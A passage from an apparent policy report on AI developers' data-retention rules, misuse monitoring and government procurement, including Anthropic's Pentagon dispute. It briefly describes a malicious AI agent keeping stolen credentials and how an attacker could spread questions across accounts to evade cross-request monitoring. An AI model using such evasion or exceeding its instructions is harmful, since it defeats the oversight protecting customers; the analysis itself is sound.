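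The questions are much more informative together than separately. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is ten times as likely as anyone else to ask each of five such questions. After one question, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are about one in 10,000, far too low to justify blocking it. After all five, the odds are about even if the questions are independent.

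A developer that keeps the text of its customers' traffic could search last week's traffic for a method of misuse it discovered today. If it kept only a running score for each account, it would have to decide in advance what to score. According to Forrester, Anthropic hoped to catch novel attacks and new jailbreaks, among other things, and also expected the data to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described an attack of this kind on roughly 50 organisations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an AI agent delegated parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Thieves can also steal customers' own passwords and access keys, and a thief using a bank's key may send requests that each look ordinary.

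All this supports storing data for some time, but not necessarily for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that it needed 30 days. A shorter period would have left less data for a thief to steal, but it would also have been easier for a patient attacker to wait out.

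### How customers and OpenAI responded

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the new models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Microsoft did so even though it also sells Claude to its customers.

Data storage would have been a problem for many of these firms even if they had trusted Anthropic completely. Anthropic later explained that an enterprise that lets another company hold its data has to notify all of its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on the safety of drugs.

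In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. By the test Spence's model suggests, the rule was unusually good evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic knew it could lose business as a result.

OpenAI did not adopt the same rule. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, it announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which it was already testing with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations. The conversations stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers in a form that only the customer's keys can unlock. If the software finds a risk, the customer gets a full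 alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against an account, and a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the conversation and appeal.

The announcement also referred to developers that had "required customers to allow their AI provider to retain sensitive content", a fairly clear reference to Anthropic. The day before, OpenAI had said it was pausing some work on training new models because of safety concerns, and Anthropic saw no need to do the same, according to Axios. So buyers could not simply conclude that OpenAI was the more accommodating developer and Anthropic the more careful one.

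A day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a similar system, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic is unlikely to have consulted that many customers overnight, so the work probably began before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's move may still have led Anthropic to announce its system sooner, because customers unhappy with the rule now had an alternative.

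Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Anthropic's Kate Jensen told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative to the rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime.

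### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. A bank that wants to use it first sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google. The bank chooses the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit logs. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that he expected these fees to be "immaterial" compared with the customer's other cloud costs.

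When the bank's employees use Claude, the classifiers that block dangerous requests still check each one as it arrives. Anthropic's software then writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage and deletes its own temporary copy. The record stays there for 30 days and can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the bank's staff can't read these records directly.

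Software periodically scans the records for patterns that suggest an attack, a stolen key or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions. Turow described occasional 15-minute scans. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the software and the data stays on that company's systems.

When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the report lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the conversations involved. It contains no prompts or answers, so the bank can feed it into its ordinary security software without spreading confidential text. The bank's security staff then review the flagged conversations, decide what to do and tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic receives an alert and some information about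 the activity, but can't open the conversations.

The table compares this with the earlier arrangements and OpenAI's system.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read a flagged conversation | Can software look for patterns across requests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero data retention before June 2026 | Nobody at the developer | Nobody at the developer, with narrow exceptions | No |
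| Anthropic's rule of 9 June | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers | Yes |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | Yes |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's staff | Yes |

The beta doesn't yet work on Microsoft's Foundry service, and it excludes some features that need to store data for other reasons, such as uploaded files. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that customers who use the system can't send large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's own servers. The same document includes a general exception that lets Anthropic keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when a customer has zero data retention. A bank's lawyers would want to settle how that exception applies to a system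 in which Anthropic is supposed to hold no conversations.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic kept the part of the rule it had said mattered most. Its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still require customers' data to be stored for 30 days, and monitoring software can still connect requests that look harmless on their own. A customer with zero data retention can't use these models without the monitoring unless Anthropic expressly allows it.

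Anthropic gave up its own staff's ability to investigate. It says human review of alerts helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have compared suspicious conversations from many companies and noticed that two attacks were alike, while a bank's staff see only their own company's conversations. Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on this data, so a new kind of attack on one customer may do less to improve protection for others.

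Separate storage could also help an attacker who has stolen keys from several companies. In the earlier example, five questions together raised the chance that an account belonged to an attacker to about 50%. If the attacker asked each question through a different company's account, each company's records would contain only one of them, and the chance based on those records would stay at about one in 10,000. Anthropic could compare alerts from different customers, but these questions might not trigger any.

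The new system also relies on customers to police themselves. Help Net Security notes that a regulated firm now has to find staff to handle the alerts. If there were 20 alerts a day and each took half an hour, they would take up ten hours of analyst time daily. A busy team might dismiss alerts without reading them properly. If a criminal front company qualified, it would receive the warnings about its own attacks. Anthropic would get an alert too, but it would have to decide without seeing the evidence whether to cut off the customer.

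In the largest, though temporary, concession, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under zero data retention from 1 September until the beta opened twelve weeks later. Nothing replaced the stored records during that time, so Anthropic went without a safeguard it had called essential weeks before. It could limit the danger by choosing which customers qualified, since a large bank is unlikely to be planning an attack. But the bank's keys could still be stolen, which was one of the reasons Anthropic had given for the retention rule.

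### Whether the rule cost Anthropic sales

The most quoted evidence of lost sales is surprisingly low business spending on Fable 5. The model accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic in Ramp's data on 70,000 companies more than two months after its release, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Businesses had usually moved to whichever model a developer presented as its most powerful.

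Price is probably the main reason. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5, released in late July, soon overtook it in business spending, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also much cheaper. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic. As an investor, Clements might prefer to blame price, which Anthropic can easily change, but the success of Opus 5 supports his explanation.

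The US export restriction, which kept Fable 5 off sale for nearly three weeks in June, also hindered adoption of the model. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, according to a company statement quoted in Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, so firms that had started to test Fable 5 had an obvious replacement. The withdrawal can't directly explain low spending in August, but a firm that had lost the model once might have hesitated to build on it again. The Financial Times reported that such worries had eased by August. It attributed much of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in June to the restriction.

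Kharazian did think the storage rule held back Fable 5. (IBTimes Australia wrongly says the government imposed the rule.) But the rule applied only to customers with zero data retention, so its effect depends on how much of the spending came from them. Suppose they accounted for a fifth of it and spent nothing on Fable 5. Since Fable 5's overall share was 11%, the other customers would have spent 13.75% of their money on it. If the affected customers had done the same without the rule, the overall share would also have been 13.75%. For the rule to have cut the share from 33% to 11%, customers with zero data retention would have to account for two-thirds of all spending. That seems unlikely among Ramp's customers, many of which are young, fast-growing companies, though it might be true of large banks.

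Anthropic could also lose a sale of Fable 5 and still sell the customer another model. The company didn't apply the rule to its latest Opus model, as Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes, so a bank that couldn't use Fable 5 could buy Opus 5 on its old terms. Anthropic would then have lost only the difference in what the bank spent, but it might have lost the whole contract if the bank needed the best model available and could get it from OpenAI.

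Anthropic discussed the problem in the October prospectus. Mowshowitz partly blamed it for the slow third quarter, but also mentioned claims that customers use AI less in the summer. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the causes.

Sales after 1 September don't settle the question either, because Anthropic changed several things at once. Fable 5.1 was a better model, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that it cut the cost of typical work by 25% compared with Fable 5, and by up to about 45% for some work by agents. Ramp's count of paying businesses doesn't help, because it wouldn't have changed when a bank already paying for Opus 5 added Fable 5.1.

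Anthropic could estimate the rule's effect on Fable's share of spending from its own records. Every customer got the lower price and the better model on 1 September, but only those with zero data retention got relief from the rule. If, for example, Fable's share rose from 2% to 12% among those customers and from 12% to 15% among the others, the price and the model would account for roughly three points of the first group's ten-point increase. The remaining seven would be a fair estimate of how much the rule had reduced Fable's share in that group. The estimate would be less reliable if regulated firms cared more or less about price than other customers did.

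### What the dispute says about customers' priorities

On one reading, customers put their data terms ahead of the judgement of the developer best known for safety. Anthropic told them that storing their conversations for 30 days was essential, promised not to train on the data and restricted who could read it. Its reputation was not enough to persuade many regulated firms to accept this, and it announced a different system within three months. The strongest evidence for this reading is the twelve weeks of zero data retention, which Anthropic gave customers before it had a replacement for the safeguard.

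But the firms' refusal is weak evidence of how much they valued Anthropic's caution. A bank bound by its contracts and by rules on confidential information could have valued that caution highly and still refused. For such a bank, zero data retention was a condition of eligibility, like the FedRAMP certification that Claude lacked for some of Microsoft's government services. A reputation for safety can't help a developer that doesn't meet such a condition. It might still have helped Anthropic once the company met the condition, but the dispute provides no evidence on that.

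The other reading is that customers helped pay for a design that gave both sides most of what they wanted. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks worked with Anthropic for months on who should hold the data and the keys, what the software could examine and when a person could look. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system before its release. Customers who use it pay for the storage and the staff who handle alerts. One professional services firm told Anthropic that the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. If many other customers are in the same position, the design could bring Anthropic new sales.

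However, these efforts may have had little to do with rewarding safety work. A bank benefits directly if the software catches a thief using its key or an agent breaking into its databases, so it would have reason to pay for the monitoring whatever it thought of Anthropic. A bank that wanted Fable with zero data retention also had little choice. The hundred or so firms that helped were large buyers willing to give their time, so they don't represent the market as a whole.

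OpenAI and Anthropic settled on nearly the same design, so their competition is less informative than it would have been if one had offered an equally good model with no monitoring across requests. Customers who cared only about their data would have chosen that model, and those who wanted a developer to look for attacks would have stayed with the other. According to Metz, OpenAI is now testing a way to hide prompts and answers from itself even while its model processes them. If that works, the two may again compete on privacy, and Anthropic would have to decide whether it could match the offer and still detect the attacks that led it to impose the rule.

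## What public agencies require and which developers they buy from

Public officials have much less freedom than a bank to make an exception for a developer they trust, because written rules set out what a contract must contain and how to choose between bids. Most of these rules are public, so anyone can check whether a developer's safety work counts in its favor.

### The two White House memoranda

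The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending by US federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on buying AI, both signed by its director, Russell Vought. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets the general rules. They have applied to new invitations to bid since the end of September 2025, but don't cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

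Under M-25-22, an agency must test the products on offer as far as it practicably can before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep testing with data the vendor can't see, and must permanently ban the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The vendor may keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract, so an agency would have had to ask whether Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5 met that standard.

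M-25-22 also suggests criteria on which agencies could score vendors, such as standard interfaces, open-source licences and transparent prices, to make it easy to change supplier. Safety research isn't among them, and good documentation of how the developer built its model is included only because it helps an agency move its tools to another vendor.

The second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), comes closer to covering developers' safety work. It carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, admit uncertainty and not favour an ideology. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test results. For some uses they can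 also ask about safety filters and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But these extra questions should concern truthfulness and neutrality, so they would cover research on catastrophic risks only incidentally.

A footnote in M-26-04 lets agencies use these documents more broadly when comparing offers, if the invitation to bid says so. An agency could therefore favor the developer that gives the more thorough account of its risks, but it is not required to.

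Such credit could be worth a lot. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives the cheapest bid 30 points for price. Other bids get points in inverse proportion to their price, so one that costs twice as much gets 15. The agency also gives up to ten points for the quality of the vendor's safety documents, and a careful developer gets nine where its rival gets four. If the rival's bid is the cheapest and the two score the same on everything else, the careful developer could charge 20% more and still tie. It would get 25 points for price (30 divided by 1.2), and its five-point lead on safety documents would make up the difference.

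Both memoranda remain in force. The Department of Energy (2026) treated them as current in a May letter on AI contracts. M-26-04 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract wording based on M-26-04. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles.

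### FedRAMP

To get FedRAMP approval, a cloud service has to satisfy an outside assessor, who checks it against a list of controls on matters such as encryption, access and backups. The list is longer for more sensitive information, and at the High level it has about 400 controls.

Anthropic's own service for agencies, Claude for Government, became generally available with High approval on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Agencies can also get Claude at that level through Amazon and Google. The approval depends on cloud security and paperwork and doesn't assess how a model behaves, so being cautious is neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to qualify.

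### A clause on lawful use, and what became of it

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic over its usage restrictions, GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing a request because of the developer's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts said in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the clause would override vendors' safety policies.

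A clause can cancel restrictions that a developer sets by contract, but not those a model learned in training, and the draft said that developers would not have to retrain their models. It left unclear who would have been at fault if an agency had asked for something lawful that Claude had learned to refuse.

After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June to limit the licence to the work described in each contract and to features the developer sells commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version, which GSA issued on 28 September, still overrides vendors' commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A developer can probably keep restrictions unrelated to the work it has agreed to do, but it can't use its standard terms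 to get out of that work.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a policy that applies immediately while GSA prepares a formal rule. It covers GSA's own contracts when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and will handle government data. Wiley Rein, another law firm, reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of approved suppliers from which agencies order.

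Two terms of the GSA policy bear directly on safety. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, and the government may run its own tests, including for safety, and suspend use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The notice requirement is the closest the American rules come to penalizing a developer for becoming less careful, but it applies only to models in service. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back new models, but no model on sale changed, so it would have had nothing to report. The requirement also covers changes that make a model perform worse, so a developer might have to report tightening its filters if the model then refused routine work.

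Companies that resell a developer's model to the government must use their best efforts to check it. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they can use FedRAMP, audit or certification documents to show that they did so. Resellers therefore have little reason to assess the developer's character.

A safety stance could count against a developer. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for this than the drafts had. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone configured a model to meet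 a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They might have to disclose a safeguard that a developer added to comply with European law.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Required of the product | Required of the developer or vendor | Credit for safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-22 | In force | Passes the agency's tests, protects its data, is easy to replace | Access and documents for testing | Not among the suggested criteria |
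| M-26-04 | In force until 11 December 2027 unless extended | Truthful and politically neutral answers | A use policy and a model, system or data card | Possible if the invitation to bid provides for it |
| FedRAMP | In force | Security controls that an outside assessor has checked | Continued security reporting | None |
| GSA clause | In force since 19 October 2026, formal rule to follow | Data protection, a record of the steps an agent took, reasonable efforts at accuracy | Notice of weaker guardrails within seven days and of security incidents within 72 hours | None |

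### Buyers in Europe and in American states

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and misuse, and to report serious incidents. These duties apply whoever the customer is, so a public body can't use them to choose between two developers that comply.

EU procurement law also limits the criteria a public body may use to choose a supplier. Award criteria must be linked to the subject of the contract. According to the preamble to the 2014 directive on public procurement, this excludes criteria about a company's general policies, such as whether it has a social responsibility policy. A city could probably give points for how thoroughly a developer tested the model on offer, since testing is part of how the developer made the product. But much of a safety reputation comes from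 things that would be much harder to justify as criteria, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or its research on models it hasn't built yet.

The EU has also published voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, with a fuller version for high-risk systems. The clauses cover the purchased system's risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 sets a similar limit by requiring award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract. In its guidance on buying AI, the government tells departments to bring in people with different expertise, examine the data and avoid dependence on one supplier, which is close to the advice in M-25-22.

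In the United States, many cities and counties use a fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José started. Vendors use it to state what their AI system is for, what data the developer trained it on, how accurate it is and where it performs badly. A frontier developer's record would appear only if the vendor chose to mention it.

California has made the largest state purchase agreement for Claude. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced in July that state departments, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price, with free training. The announcement mentions responsible use several times, but the officials it quotes praise the price and the shorter procurement process. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, wanted tools "fast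 and for the best price". Claude was the first AI assistant on the state's new purchasing portal. This might reflect a preference for Anthropic, or Anthropic, a San Francisco company, might just have been the first to agree terms.

None of these buyers has a rule directing officials to prefer the developer with the better safety record, but officials may still do so informally. Flammer found that civilian agencies gave more contract money to socially responsible companies, even though no rule at the time required it.

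### Almost free for everyone

In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its purchasing schedule on the same day. GSA (2025) described them as products of leading American AI companies, and officials said the tools had met performance and security standards, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic told agencies in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* that its safety testing made Claude especially well suited to the public sector, but this didn't get Claude listed before its rivals.

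The next day GSA (2025) announced that ChatGPT would be available for $1 per agency. Within a week GSA (2025) also announced a $1 offer for Claude, covering Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

Anthropic's price was $1 per user, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. An agency with 10,000 employees would therefore have paid $10,000 to give all of them Claude, compared with $1 in total for ChatGPT. That premium of about a million per cent is meaningless as a measure of what the agency valued, because $10,000 is also next to nothing for software that 10,000 people use.

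Prices this low can't show whether agencies would pay a premium. Usage would be better evidence from this period, since an agency could accept every offer and let its staff choose. Anthropic says that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February 2026 and that around 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude. Without the same figures for its rivals, it is unclear whether this reflects a preference for Claude or the general growth of AI in government.

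In *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, Anthropic said its $1 offer was meant to remove cost barriers. Anthropic and its competitors also had a commercial reason, since staff who spend a year learning one assistant will be reluctant to give it up when the price rises. By autumn 2026, agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. M-25-22 warns agencies against depending on one vendor, but having four offers at once protected them only if their staff had used more than one product.

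### The Pentagon's four contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security. The identical ceilings suggest that it wasn't ranking the four by safety or anything else. They are also a poor guide to spending, since the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the maximum, according to its notice of the agreement. The OpenAI deal was a prototype agreement, which lets the department avoid many ordinary procurement rules, including much of the formal comparison of bids.

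The award to xAI attracted the most criticism. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts on X, the social network xAI owned. The company apologised and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. On 14 July the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, along with those with Anthropic and Google.

xAI had low safety ratings, yet six days after one of the most embarrassing failures of any chatbot, it got the same terms as the developer best known for safety. This is only weak evidence that the department was indifferent to safety reputation, because six days is very little time in government procurement. Officials had presumably made their decision before the posts, and cancelling would have meant reversing it in public. The department also didn't drop xAI in the months that followed, which is stronger evidence of indifference.

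GSA had more time to react. Wired reported in August 2025 that GSA had been about to add xAI to its offers and that staff took the company off the list after the Hitler posts, which would explain why Grok was missing from the August announcement. Later that month, Wired reported that the White House had told GSA to put Grok back, and GSA's 42-cent agreement followed in September. If these reports are right, career officials penalised a developer for a failure of its model, and political appointees overruled them. Even then, the staff objected to the behaviour of the product they were about to buy.

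### What a 40% discount implies about a premium

The $1 offer for Claude ended on 31 October 2026. GSA had announced its replacement four days earlier. Government buyers now pay for the tokens they use at 40% below Anthropic's usual rates, with no minimum purchase. The agreement covers all three branches of the federal government as well as states, cities and tribes, although California departments can get a larger discount, 50%, through their own state. Anthropic signed the agreement while the Pentagon was still excluding the company from its work (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026).

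OpenAI had already agreed to a bigger discount. GSA announced 50% off ChatGPT models for 27 months from 1 October. The discounts alone don't show whether agencies pay a premium for Claude, because the two companies' list prices differ and their models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. That depends on costs per task, which neither company publishes. If a task cost $100 at list price with either company, an agency would pay $60 for Claude and $50 for ChatGPT after the discounts. Claude would be cheaper for any task on which its list cost was less than about 83% of OpenAI's.

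A discount doesn't rule out a premium either. Large buyers get discounts on most things, and Anthropic might have had to offer 50% if agencies had trusted it less. Still, a seller whose reputation buyers were eager to pay for would have less need to cut its price by 40%, particularly for agencies, which don't have to commit to a minimum spend to get the lower rate, while companies do.

Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the government $1 billion. If that figure represents a 40% discount from list price, Anthropic expects governments to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it, over an unspecified period. Both this estimate and GSA's claim of about $1.6 billion in savings from its AI agreements need caution. An agency that tried a product because it cost a dollar hasn't saved the full price, since it might never have paid that much.

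Anthropic's pitch to government buyers in October was mostly about saving time. It cited a four-week pilot in Utah in which 71% of 34 developers reported saving at least 20 hours, and a state team that dealt with a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic might have said more about its safety record if it expected officials to pay for it, but officials also have to justify their budgets, and hours saved are easier to put in a budget request.

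November was the first month in which many agencies had to pay for Claude based on how much they used it, and no figures for that month are public yet. Those figures will be much better evidence than anything from the period when agencies paid a dollar. If federal use of Claude falls sharply while use of ChatGPT at half price holds up, agencies probably weren't willing to pay much extra for whatever they liked about Claude.

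The Department of Health and Human Services announced in October that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), which relays reporting by Nextgov. An agency that skips competition normally has to explain in writing why no other supplier will do. The department might cite a capability, a system that already runs on Claude, or something about Anthropic itself. Large buyers rarely have to put their reasons on record, so this purchase could be especially revealing.

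### Purchases and statements of intent

Governments outside the United States have also signed agreements with frontier developers, whose announcements can make these agreements sound like sales. The simplest way to tell whether an agreement is a sale is to check whether it requires the government to pay anything.

Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July. The government and each company agreed to explore how AI could improve public services and to work together on security research, including with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The memoranda are not legally binding and include no orders for software.

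| Agreement | Price it sets | What the government must buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | None | Nothing |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | None | Nothing |
| Pentagon and OpenAI, June 2025 | Ceiling of $200 million | About $2 million committed at signing |
| California and Anthropic, July 2026 | 50% off | Nothing until a department orders |
| GSA and Anthropic, October 2026 | 40% off | Nothing until an agency orders |

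By this test, even the GSA and California agreements only list prices. They make a purchase easier, as a memorandum can. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website, starting with advice for people looking for work. The government's earlier memorandum with Anthropic had said the two would look for projects of this kind. Other agreements led to use more directly. Estonia arranged for secondary school students to use a version of ChatGPT, and Iceland ran a trial of Claude for teachers. These small countries chose different developers for their schools, as one would expect if safety records weren't deciding the choice.

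The British memoranda give safety work a role that it doesn't have under procurement rules. The government runs its own institute for testing frontier models, so it wants access to those models and to the people who build them, and a developer with a serious research programme has more to offer. But OpenAI got much the same agreement five months after Anthropic, and the officials who value the research work in a different office from those who buy the software. Anthropic's cooperation with the institute could bring it goodwill and early conversations with ministers, but it would still have to win any contract under award criteria that relate to the product.

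## The Pentagon dispute and its effect on Anthropic's sales

The Pentagon already knew Anthropic's usage restrictions when it signed an agreement with the company in July 2025. It had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March of that year. Anthropic's policy for the department forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human decision. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these two restrictions, and the government moved to exclude it. Within two weeks, Anthropic executives told a court under oath how many private customers were having doubts about doing business with the company.

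### From the contract to the exclusion

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, allowing offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on government systems. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

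In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a claim that a buyer could test and that a better model might make out of date. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. This second objection is about what a government should be allowed to do, so improving Claude would not resolve it.

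The department's supporters think such judgements belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Even a commander with no plans to use Claude for either purpose could reasonably object to that.

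On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were understandable, but that no other supplier had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets the government exclude it. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

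President Trump announced the next afternoon that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many other agencies cut off or suspended access within days.

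OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the exclusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two closely resemble the limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

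It is unclear how much OpenAI's limits restrict the department. If Hegseth's January order applied to OpenAI's contract, the limits may only restate what the Pentagon already considers unlawful. Alternatively, OpenAI may have won real concessions by negotiating more quietly. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he runs a competitor. A private customer who compared the two companies' stated limits that summer would have found little difference between them.

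### The California ruling

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description.

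By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the department in the press.

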